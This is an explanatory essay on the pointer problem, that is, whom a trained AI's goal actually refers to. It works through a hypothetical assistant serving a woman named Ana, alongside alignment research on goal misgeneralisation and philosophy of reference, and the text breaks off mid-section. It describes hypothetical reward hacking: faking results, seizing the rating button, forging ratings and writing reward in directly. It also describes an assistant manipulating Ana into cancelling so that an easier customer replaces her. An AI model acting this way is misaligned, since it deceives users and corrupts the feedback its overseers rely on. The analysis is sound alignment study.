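# Who a superhuman AI would take "the humans" to be: the pointer problem for an AI's beneficiaries

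## What it means for an AI's goal to be about particular people

The pointer problem for an AI's beneficiaries concerns the link between an AI system's goal and the people its developers mean it to serve. Developers can train a system to behave helpfully, but that behaviour depends on an internal concept of whom to help. The concept forms during training from whatever the system can detect, such as typed requests, ratings and words of thanks, and no programmer writes it down. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, worry that such a concept could pick out the right people while the system is weak and something else once it is very capable. The worry is mostly about superhuman systems, but the same problem can be seen in a case with one machine and one person.

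Suppose a company trains an assistant for a single customer, Ana. She types requests, and the assistant drafts her letters, argues with her health insurer and books physiotherapy for her bad back. After each job, Ana rates the result. The training software turns her rating into a reward, a number it uses to adjust the assistant's internal parameters so that whatever led to a high rating becomes more likely next time. After some months, the assistant is very good at these jobs. A beneficiary is anyone whose good or wishes an AI's goal is about, and Ana is this assistant's intended beneficiary. What inside the assistant makes its goal about her?

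We can't yet conclude from the letters that the system's goal is to help Ana. A system whose goal was to collect high ratings, or to satisfy whatever text appeared in its instruction box, would have written the same letters, because Ana wrote all the text and gave all the ratings during training. Text and ratings are proxy features, meaning observable signs that accompany the intended beneficiary in training but could, in principle, appear without her.

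### Where Ana is in the system

A capable assistant needs a world model, an internal representation of what exists and how it behaves. The assistant receives only characters and numbers as input, so Ana is a latent variable in this model, something the assistant infers but never observes directly.

Hidden quantities can make a model simpler. Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, gives the example of five quantities that all vary together. A modeller can link every pair, which takes ten links, or can posit a sixth, hidden quantity that accounts for the correlations, which takes five. People tend to prefer the hidden quantity when it fits the data at least as well, shortens the description or makes the model faster to run. Ana's assistant sees complaints about a chair, physiotherapy bookings, insurance forms, messages that get shorter on bad days, and ratings.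 The simplest explanation for all of these is one woman with a sore back, so a good world model will probably contain something that roughly corresponds to her.

That puts Ana in the model. It does not yet put her in the goal, and the difference is easiest to see in a system whose parts have labels. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use the example of PlaNet, an agent from 2018 that plans with three learned components:

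- a state estimate, q(s_t | o_≤t, a_<t), which infers the hidden state of the world s at time t from the observations o so far and the actions a already taken
- a transition model, p(s_t | s_t−1, a_t−1), which predicts how one state and one action lead to the next state
- a reward model, p(r_t | s_t), which predicts the reward r that goes with a state.

PlaNet generates many candidate action sequences and uses the transition model to predict where each would lead. It adds up the rewards that the reward model predicts along the way, and refines its plan towards the sequences with high totals. Ngo and colleagues say that a system has internally-represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes.

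If Ana's assistant has the same design, its estimated state includes b, the condition of Ana's back, and k, the rating that the software records. The reward model might depend on b, on k, or on a mixture of the two. A pointer, here, is whatever makes the goal depend on one of these variables and not the other. The referent is what the variable picks out in the world, which is the state of Ana's spine for b and a database entry for k. As long as b and k rise and fall together, an assistant planning for either one behaves impeccably.

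Real language models do not have separate, labelled parts for outcomes, predictions and plans. Ngo and colleagues extend their definition to a single network that represents all three implicitly, and they leave open how far existing networks do so. A pointer in such a network could be spread across many parameters, or there could be several conflicting pointers. The labelled version is a simplification, but it distinguishes having a variable for Ana from having a goal that depends on that variable, which are easy to confuse.

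### Reward and goal

The assistant's goal may differ from its reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system has been optimised to do from what the system itself optimises for, if it optimises for anything. In the paper's example, a designer searches through possible objects for one that keeps water in a bottle and arrives at a bottle cap, which does this well but has no goal of its own.

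Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Ana's five stars strengthen the computations that ran just before she gave them, but the assistant need not come to seek five stars. Turner also predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (the method of adjusting a neural network by reward) will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. That prediction is contested. Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, compare it with two rival forecasts, that powerful AIs will pursue reward itself and that they will end up with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. They observe that the same reasoning supports all three, since an AI with any of these motivations would behave in ways that score highly in training. Ana's ratings therefore constrain what the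 assistant does in training but leave much open about what goal it acquires.

Hubinger and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a toy agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The training objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In these mazes, it is equivalent to an objective that gives the same reward for reaching anything red. In an environment with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to either the doors or the red objects.

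They call the gap between the training objective and the objective the system has learned the inner alignment problem, and the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intended the outer alignment problem. Applied strictly, these definitions have an odd consequence for Ana's assistant. If the training objective is the recorded rating, an assistant that cares only about the recorded rating has no inner alignment problem. Ngo and colleagues use "inner alignment" more loosely, for the problem of ensuring that a system learns desirable goals, and that usage suits this subject better. Inner misalignment will therefore mean that the goal a system has learned conflicts with the one its developers intended, even if the rewards were correct.

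Inner misalignment shows itself as goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the intended objective R and the objective the agent appears to optimise in a changed environment R′. Their best-known agent ran to the far end of a video-game level, where the coin had always been in training, and ignored coins placed elsewhere. They say this failure requires a proxy that correlates with R in training but not later, though such a proxy is not sufficient because the agent might still have learned R. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the failure can happen even when all the training feedback was correct. They also require that the system still be able to do the intended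 task in the new setting, since otherwise it has lost a capability rather than misgeneralised its goal.

Suppose an assistant has served Ana well for months, and she has rated it honestly and carefully, never giving it a star it hadn't earned. Then she hurts her back badly and has to go to hospital. If the assistant's goal is about Ana, it keeps the insurer from bothering her and leaves her alone. If its goal is about ratings, it may try to get one more from her before the ambulance comes. If its goal is about the text in the instruction box, it may take orders from whoever opens her laptop. All three assistants would be competent, and nothing in the months of good service would have distinguished them.

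Shah and colleagues attribute goals to a system from its behaviour alone, without requiring that it represent a goal internally. That is a reasonable way to describe a failure after it has happened. It is less useful beforehand, when different possible goals would produce the same behaviour. Whom the goal is about then depends on what is going on inside the system or on what it would do in situations nobody has yet set up.

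### Wentworth's pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) starts from the human side rather than the machine's and finds a difficulty there too.

Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by showing him snapshots of possible worlds and asking him to rank the worlds. Nobody can take in a whole world, so he judges each one by its snapshots. Suppose a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country in one world but not in another. The snapshots look much the same, so he ranks the two worlds about equally, although he would far prefer the one without the genocide. Then suppose some snapshots do show mass graves, probably in news broadcasts, and he ranks those worlds low. The AI now has evidence that worlds with graves on the news are bad and that worlds with unreported graves are acceptable, so it may conclude that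 he prefers genocides to be "under-the-radar".

An AI should optimise the things people value and not their estimates of those things, but Wentworth claims that this requirement is hard even to state properly. He models a person as an agent with a causal model of the world, whose variables are X, and a utility function u(X) that scores how good things are. The agent picks actions to maximise E[u(X)], the expected value of that score. Most of the variables in X, such as trees, cars and other people, are latent, meaning that the agent does not observe them directly as it does the light that reaches its eye. The agent never learns the true value of u. Someone can want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily and never find out whether he is. Someone can also care about the happiness of strangers without ever thinking about them, because choosing between two actions only requires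 comparing what the actions change.

But these latent variables belong to the person's model, and an AI with a different model may have nothing that matches them. Wentworth's extreme example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is to say whether any functions of variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, which ones do, and what "correspond" means. The AI could adopt the person's model, but it would then adopt the model's mistakes too, and if it keeps its own, better model, the inputs to the person's utility function may be undefined there. Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures does not solve this, because people cannot trace all the consequences of an action, their models may be wrong about the consequences they do trace, and some actions will not fit their models at all, just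 as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern thinker's model.

This problem is less severe for beneficiaries in one respect. Wentworth grants that some latent variables do correspond to structure in the world. Even an alien could notice that trees form a recurring pattern and learn about others by studying one. Ana, like a tree and unlike a ghost, exists in the world. When her developers say "help Ana", their idea of her matches a real person, and the assistant's model very likely has a match for her too. But the model also has near-matches, such as the holder of Ana's account or the source of the text, and having a good match does not ensure that the goal refers to it.

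### One cluster, several problems

Demski wrote his essay because readers of Wentworth's were taking different difficulties to be the main one. In the background he puts Goodhart's law, roughly that optimising hard for an approximation of what one values tends to produce something one does not value. Then he separates five problems, which look like this in Ana's case:

- Amplified values: Ana cannot follow enough of a plan's consequences to judge it well, and it is unclear what judging it better on her behalf would mean.
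- The compressed pointer: her developers cannot write out everything Ana values, so they need some small piece of information that directs the assistant to go and learn it.
- Identifiability: what Ana does is compatible with many different sets of wishes. Demski cites a result of Stuart Armstrong's on which even a preference for simple explanations does not single out the right set, and may allow one with every preference reversed.
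- Ontology mismatch: the assistant may divide up the world without using the categories in which Ana's wishes are framed. Demski takes this to be Wentworth's main subject.
- Wireheading and manipulation: the assistant may seize control of its own feedback, or may change Ana into someone easier to satisfy.

The compressed pointer is the most relevant to the question of beneficiaries. Demski describes its appeal this way: a system could have the goal of cooperating with humans while knowing very little about them. But the less the goal specifies about what humans want, the more the outcome depends on what "humans" refers to.

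His treatment of ontology mismatch raises the same issue less obviously. He supposes that people want to be rid of depression but can only think of it as a single hidden condition, while an AI models it as many symptoms that reinforce one another and has no variable for depression as such. The AI would fail if it settled on convincing people that depression was gone. Demski's test is that people should have grounds to believe that the AI's estimate tracks the truth about the thing they care about. If the AI's estimate only has to agree with theirs, it can pass by fooling them. For Ana, the assistant's estimate of b should follow the state of her back, not her opinion of it. This is a good test, but it assumes that the back in question is hers.

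### A concept without a pointer

An assistant might know Ana well enough to predict which chair will hurt her and which letter from the insurer will keep her awake, while the part of it that scores plans uses only k. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish internalising an objective, so that it becomes the system's own, from merely modelling it, so that it is among the system's beliefs. Ngo and colleagues similarly argue against assuming that a highly capable system would understand what its developers wanted and adopt it. A fairly simple training algorithm, rather than the system itself, selects the system's goals, favouring low training error and whatever else the method happens to favour, such as simplicity.

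Even if the network has a variable for Ana, the developers need either to know which variable it is or to have a training signal that depends on Ana and not on anything that merely correlates with her. Demski, replying to a comment on his essay, describes the general failure as identifying the process that generates feedback too literally with what the feedback was meant to teach. He adds that training which judges only outputs cannot distinguish a system that has learned the intended concept from one that models the feedback process.

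### What Ana wants, who Ana is, and whether the system cares

Let the function W(p, x) measure how well a state of the world x serves the good or the wishes of a person p. An assistant with the right goal would choose the action with the highest expected W(p, x), with p set to Ana. Working out what people want means finding W, and most of the difficulties in Wentworth's essay and on Demski's list concern this task. Working out who the people are means fixing p. Whether the system cares depends on whether this quantity affects its choices, not on whether it could calculate the quantity if asked. A con artist who has studied Ana for months knows exactly who she is and what she wants, but doesn't care whether she gets it.

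The two problems overlap in practice, because an assistant that is wrong about p will gather its evidence about W from the wrong source and then be wrong about both. But the pointer problem for beneficiaries is the problem of fixing p, and a complete solution for W would not solve it. If researchers gave the assistant a W that was correct for every person, but training had set p to "whoever is typing in the instruction box", then the assistant would faithfully serve the wishes of a thief who logged in with Ana's password. Ana presumably wishes for nobody to impersonate her, and a complete account of her wishes would include this, but the assistant would not act on it because it would be consulting the thief's wishes instead of hers.

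## What "the people I help" could mean to a trained system

A thief who logs in with Ana's password gets the assistant's full service if its concept of whom to help amounts to "whoever is typing". With a different concept, the assistant might serve him only until it found out who he was. At least six concepts fit the months in which it worked well for Ana:

- The reward-giver is whoever supplies the ratings that the training software turns into reward. Ana gives every star, so in training this is Ana.
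- The text source is whoever's words arrive in the instruction box. This is Ana too, since nobody else uses her laptop.
- The approver is whatever shows approval, through stars, thanks or a cheerful tone. All of these come from Ana in training, but nothing in the concept requires a person at all.
- The role-holder is whoever counts as the customer. The company could go by its contract or by the password, and Ana has both.
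- Ana herself is one particular woman, whatever she types or rates and whatever account she holds.
- Human beings in general include Ana, who happens to be the one the assistant can do most for.

The concept of human beings in general fits a little less well than the others. An assistant working for everyone might argue less hard with Ana's insurer if it expected other policyholders to pay for her physiotherapy. But most of its work is letters and appointments, where helping Ana does almost no harm to other people, so the difference would rarely show. A trained system could also blend these concepts, or use different ones for different jobs.

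### Four changes that separate the concepts

The concepts stop picking out the same person when Ana's circumstances change. A thief might take over her account, typing the instructions and giving the ratings while she remains the customer on the contract. A program someone installed on her laptop might type the instructions while she goes on rating the results. Someone with access to the company's database might forge her ratings while she goes on typing the instructions. Or Ana might cancel her subscription, and the company might give the assistant to a new customer, Ben. Each entry below shows whether the concept still picks out Ana and, if not, who or what it picks out instead.

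| Concept | A thief takes over her account | A program types in her place | Someone forges her ratings | She leaves and Ben replaces her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-giver | No: the thief | Yes | No: the forger | No: Ben |
| Text source | No: the thief | No: the program, or its author | Yes | No: Ben |
| Approver | No: the thief | Yes | Partly: the forged stars count too | No: Ben |
| Role-holder | Yes by contract, no by password | Yes by contract, unclear by password | Yes | No: Ben |
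| Ana herself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human beings in general | Yes, and the thief as well | Yes, with everyone else | Yes, and the forger as well | Yes, and Ben as well |

These entries concern whom a concept picks out, which is different from whom the assistant would obey. An assistant whose goal is about Ana herself may still follow the thief's orders, because it cannot see who is at the keyboard. But it would be making a mistake, and good evidence of the theft would change what it did. An assistant with the text-source concept makes no mistake when it serves the thief, because the thief is the one typing, so it could learn all about the theft and carry on.

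If "the people I help" means human beings in general, Ana stays among the beneficiaries whatever happens, but she has no special claim on the assistant. The assistant would turn the thief away only if serving him did more harm than good overall, so the four yeses in this row are less reassuring than they look.

### When the assistant should follow the role

The row for Ana herself is not the right one, even though it also has a yes in every column. Once Ben is paying for the assistant, it should write his letters. It no longer works for Ana, although she still matters in some ways. For example, the assistant shouldn't tell Ben about her back.

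The case is clearer when an employer replaces an operator. Suppose a physiotherapy clinic employs Dev to run its booking assistant, then replaces him with Mara. The assistant should now take instructions from Mara instead of Dev, however generously he rated its work. Dev was a principal, someone whose instructions the clinic wanted the assistant to follow. The main beneficiaries were the patients, and they haven't changed. An assistant that had become attached to Dev as an individual would wrongly keep following his instructions after the clinic replaced him.

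Following the role is right only if the role changed hands properly, which is hard to tell from the inputs. The assistant sees unfamiliar typing habits and a valid password both when the clinic replaces Dev and when someone steals his login, but the clinic authorized only the first change. So a good concept of the role has to include who may fill it, and the assistant needs a way to identify those people. "The clinic's owner" is another role, which somebody could also usurp. Identifying them probably has to rest eventually on something other than another password, such as particular people the assistant knows about or the law on who owns the clinic.

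### The strawberry and the picture of a strawberry

Ana's back improves, she feels better, she clicks on a star, the software records the rating k, and the training program computes a reward. Causes in this chain that are near the assistant's inputs, such as the record of k, are called proximal, and those further back, such as Ana or the state of her back, are called distal. A concept the assistant forms from its inputs could be about any link in the chain.

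The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, describes the difficulty with strawberries. A teacher shows an AI various objects and sorts them into strawberries and non-strawberries, but all the AI gets is a pattern of pixels from a webcam. It may learn a causal goal concept, which is about the strawberry that produced the pattern, or a sensory goal concept, which is about the pattern. A picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam satisfies the sensory concept and does nothing for the causal one. (Yudkowsky calls the strawberry a "proximal cause" of the image. Measured from the pixels, and in the sense just defined, it is the distal one.)

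He proposes a small demonstration that he thinks would still be hard to build. The algorithm would have a causal model of its surroundings and could learn concepts at any level of that model, including raw sense data. It could also fool its own senses or make fake objects, and it would pass if it still pursued only the real objects. He refers readers to *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* for a longer account, in which the causal chain behind the teacher's labels starts at a strawberry farm and runs through the user who carries the fruit to a pedestal. An AI that has learned to look beyond the pixels therefore still has to choose which of several causes the labels refer to.

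Arbital's *Environmental goals* works through a similar case with an apricot. The designers want an apricot on a plate. A person watches the plate and presses a button when there is one, and the press gives the agent its reward. The arrangement may fail if the agent can do any of four things, each of which has a counterpart for Ana:

- It makes cheap fake apricots that fool the person. Ana's assistant writes a letter that looks splendid to her but that the insurer will reject.
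- It takes control of the button. The assistant uses her laptop to click on the stars.
- It changes the relation between the button and what it perceives. The assistant alters the software so that one star counts as five.
- It takes over the reward channel. The assistant writes the number in directly.

Arbital traces all four to the same mistake, which is training the agent to want a particular perception when the designers wanted something in the world. It also gives a toy problem, untested at the time, that makes the distinction exact. Variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. The agent receives a complex input, such as the video, and a simple reward R. The designers first restrict its actions, for instance by clipping each number in its output to the range from 0 to 0.5. Only E₁ to Eₘ can then vary, the other variables stay at 0, and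 R equals E₁. When the designers lift the restriction, some of those other variables can produce reward while E₁ is 0, and more easily than apricots can.

A successful agent would use its new freedom to get E₁ more effectively, while an agent whose goal was R would take the easier route. Arbital adds that no part of S may be a perfect and unalterable sign of E₁, because an agent that had only learned to pursue that sign would then look successful. For Ana, E₁ would be 1 when she is better off.

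Any real apricot on the plate will do for an agent that cares about apricots, but Ana's assistant has to serve Ana in particular. It could avoid all four failures, with honest letters, real clicks and sound software, and still be working for the thief, because he is a real person who is really satisfied. He also fits the causal concept "whoever caused this text". Serving Ana therefore requires moving the assistant's goal from its inputs to their causes, but that doesn't determine which person the goal is about.

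At the end of the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky discusses an approach to the toy problem that trains the agent not to interfere with its own reward. He thinks it is worth trying, but suspects that the agent may learn only to avoid interfering itself. He would have more hope that an agent that had identified apricots as its goal would keep producing them if somebody else started meddling with the button. Forged ratings pose the same problem, because an assistant that would never forge a rating itself might still work for someone who does.

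### Descriptions that move and descriptions that stick

The distinction between attributive and referential uses of a description separates the rows of the table better than proximal and distal do. Keith Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, argued that people use phrases of the form "the so-and-so" in both ways. Someone who finds Smith brutally killed may say "Smith's murderer is insane", meaning whoever did it, which is the attributive use. Someone watching Jones behave oddly while on trial for the murder may say the same sentence about Jones. This is the referential use, where the description is just a way to pick him out. If it turns out that Smith killed himself, the person who found the body has called nobody insane, but the person in the courtroom has still said something about Jones.

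Orders work the same way. Donnellan's example is "Bring me the book on the table." Used referentially, it is an order for a particular book, and a helpful person who finds the table bare may bring the book lying beside it and ask whether that was the one. But suppose the owner of an antique table gives the order after hearing that someone has put a book on it, where nothing should be. If there is no book on the table, nobody can obey the order, even by bringing a book from the floor.

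"Help the customer" can be an attributive or a referential order. The concepts of the reward-giver, the text source and the role-holder are all attributive, so an assistant with one of them helps anyone who fits the description. The concept of Ana herself is referential. An assistant with that concept has a reason to ask whom its developers meant when the description stops fitting her, as the person with the wrong book does.

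Donnellan also argues that the speaker's beliefs do not determine which way the speaker is using a description. Even if everyone is convinced that Jones is guilty, someone who reasons that anybody who killed Smith so horribly must be insane is using the description attributively. If the killer turns out to be someone else, and insane, the speaker can claim to have been right. Likewise, an assistant can know that Ana is the customer while its goal is about whoever the customer is. If asked who its customer is, it would give the same answer whether its goal was about Ana in particular or about whoever the customer is.

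For Donnellan, the use depends on what the speaker intends, and he sees no ambiguity in the grammar or, as far as he can tell, in the meanings of the words. Intention is harder to apply to a trained system, because Ana's developers have intentions but the training algorithm receives only the numbers they feed it. Feuerlein, in *Donnellan's Distinction*, reports Saul Kripke's objection that the distinction may matter for how people communicate without refuting the theory Donnellan was attacking, Bertrand Russell's. An AI's designers can leave that dispute alone because it concerns when an English sentence is true, while they need to know whom the AI's goal applies to when different people come to fit the description.

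Kripke (1980) draws the contrast more sharply in *Naming and Necessity*. He treats a name as a rigid designator, meaning that it still refers to the same individual when people use it to describe how things might have gone. "Aristotle was fond of dogs" is true of an imagined history if Aristotle himself was fond of dogs in it, but "The last great philosopher of antiquity was fond of dogs" may be about someone else, if someone else was the last great philosopher in that history.

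An assistant that plans is always comparing ways things might go, so rigidity makes a practical difference. Recall W(p, x), which measures how well an outcome x serves a person p, and let d(x) be whoever fits the description "the customer" in that outcome. The assistant could be trying to maximise any of these:

- W(Ana, x), which works like a name. The assistant judges every plan by what it does for Ana.
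- W(d(x), x), which works like an attributive description. The assistant judges each plan by how well it serves whoever would then be the customer.
- W(d(x₀), x), where x₀ is the situation on the first day. The description picks out Ana once, and after that the goal stays with her.

An assistant that maximises W(d(x), x) can improve its score either by making Ana better off or by arranging for the customer to be someone easier to please. Ana's back problem is hard to solve, while Ben mostly wants restaurant bookings. If Ana seems to be thinking of cancelling, the assistant therefore has a reason to encourage her to cancel.

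The version with x₀ corresponds to Kripke's claim that a description can fix what a name refers to without being what the name means, as in his example of the naming of Neptune. So a concept that starts from proxy features need not be bad. "Whoever rated my work on the first day" picks out Ana, and it does no harm if the goal then tracks Ana and no longer depends on the ratings.

None of these formulas quite fits the clinic. The assistant should switch from Dev to Mara when the clinic tells it to, which the formulas with a fixed person do not allow. But Mara's simpler instructions should not give the assistant a reason to work towards Dev's dismissal, and under the formula with d(x) they do.

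### Ana, Ana or a thief, or the text

Philosophers of mind have long asked whether a thought is about a thing or about something that merely accompanies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* surveys theories on which a thought is about dogs because dogs cause thoughts of that type. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, set out two difficulties for such theories.

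The disjunction problem arises because things other than dogs, such as a fox in the distance, can also cause the thought. A theory must then explain why the thought is about dogs and not about dogs-or-distant-foxes. If it were about dogs-or-distant-foxes, nobody who took a fox for a dog would be mistaken, and a theory that makes mistakes impossible must be wrong. The distality problem arises because a dog causes the thought by way of the eye, so a theory must also explain why the thought is about the dog and not about the state of the retina.

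Ana's assistant has both problems. When the thief takes over her account, it matters whether the assistant's concept covers only Ana or also anyone else with her login. When someone forges her ratings, it matters whether the concept refers to her or to the record of what she thought.

Roche and Sober examine theories that use only probabilities and the order of causes. In one of the simplest, a mental state b has the content X if and only if X is certain given that b occurs, or Pr(X | B) = 1, where B is the proposition that b is occurring. Let b be the assistant's concept of the one it helps, and take the probabilities from the frequencies in training. Whenever b was active, Ana was typing, text had arrived in the instruction box, and it was true that Ana or a thief was typing. All of these have probability 1, so the theory gives b several contents at once. Another theory they examine requires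 X to be more probable, given B, than any rival. These candidates tie, so b has no content under that theory.

Roche and Sober go through eight basic theories and 240 hybrids. Some can deal with the disjunction problem and some with the distality problem, but none can deal with both. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to work out whom a system's concept is about from how often the concept occurred together with various things in the world. It does not rule out causal theories that draw on something besides probabilities, and Roche and Sober find some promise in one of the three responses they consider.

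### Whether history fixes the referent

Ana caused every message and rating that shaped the assistant's concept, so one could argue that the concept is about her and that the thief is merely exploiting it.

This view has much in its favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. It looks equally like both, but it is a photo of Judy because of the part she played in producing it. Resemblance would be a poor guide to Ana too. If her back healed, she changed jobs and she started writing long, chatty messages, an impersonator who had studied her old ones might match the assistant's picture of Ana better than she did.

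Kripke's account of names has the same advantage. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it passes from speaker to speaker until someone who has only overheard it can talk about Richard Feynman while knowing little more than that he is a famous physicist. For Kripke, the actual chain determines who the name refers to, not the speaker's beliefs about the chain. If someone learned the name "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator, but wrongly remembers getting it from a man who uses it for a German spy, the name still refers to the orator. On this account, an assistant could be wrong about a great deal in Ana's life and still have a concept of Ana.

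Ana caused the assistant's concept through many other things, including her keyboard, her account and the database, and each of these was part of the causal chain every time. If the concept is about its cause, we still need to know whether that means Ana or one of these other causes.

Fred Dretske tried to solve the corresponding problem for minds by appealing to a training period. As the Stanford Encyclopedia presents it, a teacher trains a learner to distinguish dogs from foxes, stuffed dogs and other lookalikes until some internal state acquires the function of responding to dogs. If a fox triggers that state after training, the learner has made a mistake. One familiar objection is that nobody can say when learning is over. This is less of a problem for a neural network if its developers stop adjusting its parameters on a known date.

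The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a more damaging objection. A learner who takes a fox for a dog just after training ends would have done the same just before, had a fox come by, so the learner may have learned "dog or fox" all along. Similarly, if the thief had logged in on the last day of training, the assistant would very likely have treated him as the one to help. Philosophers who want to explain meaning without presupposing it cannot answer that the teacher meant dogs. The developers can answer that they meant Ana, but this establishes only what the concept ought to be about.

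Fodor's own proposal was that foxes trigger the thought only because dogs do. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would too, but dogs could still trigger it if foxes didn't. This gives the right answer in the theft case. The thief's messages get a response only because Ana's did, so the concept is about Ana.

But the same test gives the wrong answer for the links between Ana and the concept. Suppose all the assistant's contact with her goes through the instruction box. If text stopped triggering the concept, Ana would stop triggering it too. If Ana phoned people instead of typing, she would no longer trigger it, but text still would. The concept depends on Ana only through the text, so by Fodor's test it is about the text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this argument for thoughts about dogs, with the caveat that it unrealistically assumes a single visual path from the dog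 to the thought, when real dogs can also be heard. The entry argues that adding more paths changes the problem without solving it. For an assistant that knows its customer only through a text box, the single-path assumption is nearly true.

### What training selected the concept for

Teleological theories appeal to a different part of the history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that they rely on a notion of function from biology. An item's function is usually what natural selection or a similar process selected it for. Abram Demski adopts a version of this in *Teleosemantics!* (2023), where a symbol means what something has optimised it to reflect accurately. He likes that this explains why a map is about a territory and not the reverse. Each carries the same information about the other, but the mapmaker optimises only the map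 to match.

This is more promising for the assistant's world model, where a variable for Ana is worth having because it tracks a woman whose bad days show up in many different ways. But even this case is open to argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey of causal theories describes rabbits with neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. Selection would have favoured the same neurons if they detected things that look like dogs. Defenders of the theory reply that dogs eat rabbits and lookalikes don't, so avoiding dogs explains why these rabbits survived.

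Applied strictly to the assistant's goal, the defence that works for dogs seems to favour the rating over Ana. Low ratings eliminated the unsuccessful versions of the assistant. Ana's back affected the parameters only through the ratings she gave, and a forged rating would have changed them in the same way. One could answer that the company also did some selecting. If it kept this version because customers like Ana were better off with it, that is a reason to call Ana's good the assistant's function. But the company's choice and the training algorithm's adjustments may well have favoured different things.

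Even a variable that is about Ana may not be the one the assistant uses to score its plans. An example about twins makes the point more generally. PhilPapers' *Externalism and Mental Causation* describes the view that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. On this view, a person on Earth thinks about water, while their physically identical twin on a planet with a lookalike liquid thinks about that liquid. The puzzle is how this fits with the idea that thoughts cause behaviour because of their content.

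Suppose the company trains a second assistant on a program that simulates a customer, and the program's messages and ratings happen to match Ana's character for character. If the rest of the training is the same, the two assistants end up with identical parameters. If history fixes the referent, the first assistant's concept is about Ana and the second's is about a program, or about nobody. Yet they would respond to any given input in the same way. If one would stop obeying the thief on learning of the theft, so would the other. Whatever makes the first assistant loyal to Ana must also be present in the second, which has never had anything to do with her. So even if history fixes what the concept means, it may not fix what the system optimises, which is what the developers need to know.

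*Teleosemantics & Swampman* discusses a related case, a man who forms by a freak accident in a swamp and so has no past. In one version of the theory it describes, his thoughts still have meaning because we can make sense of them as optimised to match the world, much as we can make sense of a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming a desire to win. That version would treat the twin assistants alike, which is more useful for predicting what they will do, but it bases meaning on how a system works now, not on its history.

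History can still matter if the system's goal refers to it. Kripke holds that people who pick up a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, a causal chain leads back to the emperor, but the name now refers to the aardvark. The assistant's counterpart to this intention would be a goal of helping whoever in fact sent the messages in its training, which is the goal with x₀ again. The twins could both have this goal and still start out alike. But if each then read the records of its own training, Ana's assistant would have a reason to go on helping Ana after the theft, and the other would discover that its customer had been a program.

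## Why training may not settle which concept is learned

Ana's company wants its assistant to learn a concept that keeps it helping her, or whoever properly takes over as its customer. But the training software uses only inputs, actions and ratings. If two concepts of whom to help lead to the same actions throughout training, they get the same ratings, so something else must determine which one the assistant learns.

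### When two concepts tie

Let x₁ to xₙ be the situations that come up in training, let c₁ be "Ana herself" and let c₂ be "whoever typed the text". Write π(c, x) for what a competent assistant with concept c does in situation x. Suppose that

π(c₁, xᵢ) = π(c₂, xᵢ) for every i from 1 to n.

An assistant with c₁ and an assistant with c₂ then write the same letters and get the same ratings, so they have the same training loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces. Even an ideal learner would be stuck here. It would start with some degree of belief in each concept and update on the training data D by Bayes' rule:

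P(c₁ | D) / P(c₂ | D) = [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] × [P(D | c₁) / P(D | c₂)]

Both concepts predict the data equally well, so the last ratio is 1 and training doesn't change the odds. Ten more years of letters wouldn't change them either, because Ana would type all of those requests too.

Shah and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for neural networks. Training searches for parameters that make the network score well on the training data. Two settings of the parameters may both do so but behave differently after training. Which one training finds depends on the network's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to learn some functions that fit the data rather than others, and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values. So the company could conceivably train its assistant twice on the same records and get one assistant loyal to Ana and another loyal to her login.

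Ties come from features of the world that never change during training. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that arranges Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always meets her friends in restaurants. It may learn to book restaurants when it should have learned to book whatever she prefers. Once the pandemic starts, it keeps reserving tables although it knows she would rather have a video call. There are always many such fixed features. Shah and colleagues also mention cheap clean water and the absence of a major world war. For Ana's assistant, one fixed feature is that Ana does the typing.

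This argument shows only that the ratings don't determine which concept the network learns. The network's inductive biases could still lead it to the right concept every time. Shah and colleagues accept that these biases will typically make one outcome much more likely than the other, but they don't predict which. If the biases strongly favor concepts of people who persist over time over concepts of text sources, Ana has little to worry about.

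The assistant may also learn more than one concept. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, a page from If Anyone Builds It's online book supplement, describes an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner, and would most likely end up with a collection of such preferences. Ana's assistant could similarly care a little about her, a little about her thanks and a little about clearing the instruction box, in proportions that training never tested.

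### When Ana rates a job wrongly

The concepts fit the training data equally well only if Ana's ratings are right, and some of them won't be. She might give five stars to a chair that feels wonderful for a week and then makes her back worse.

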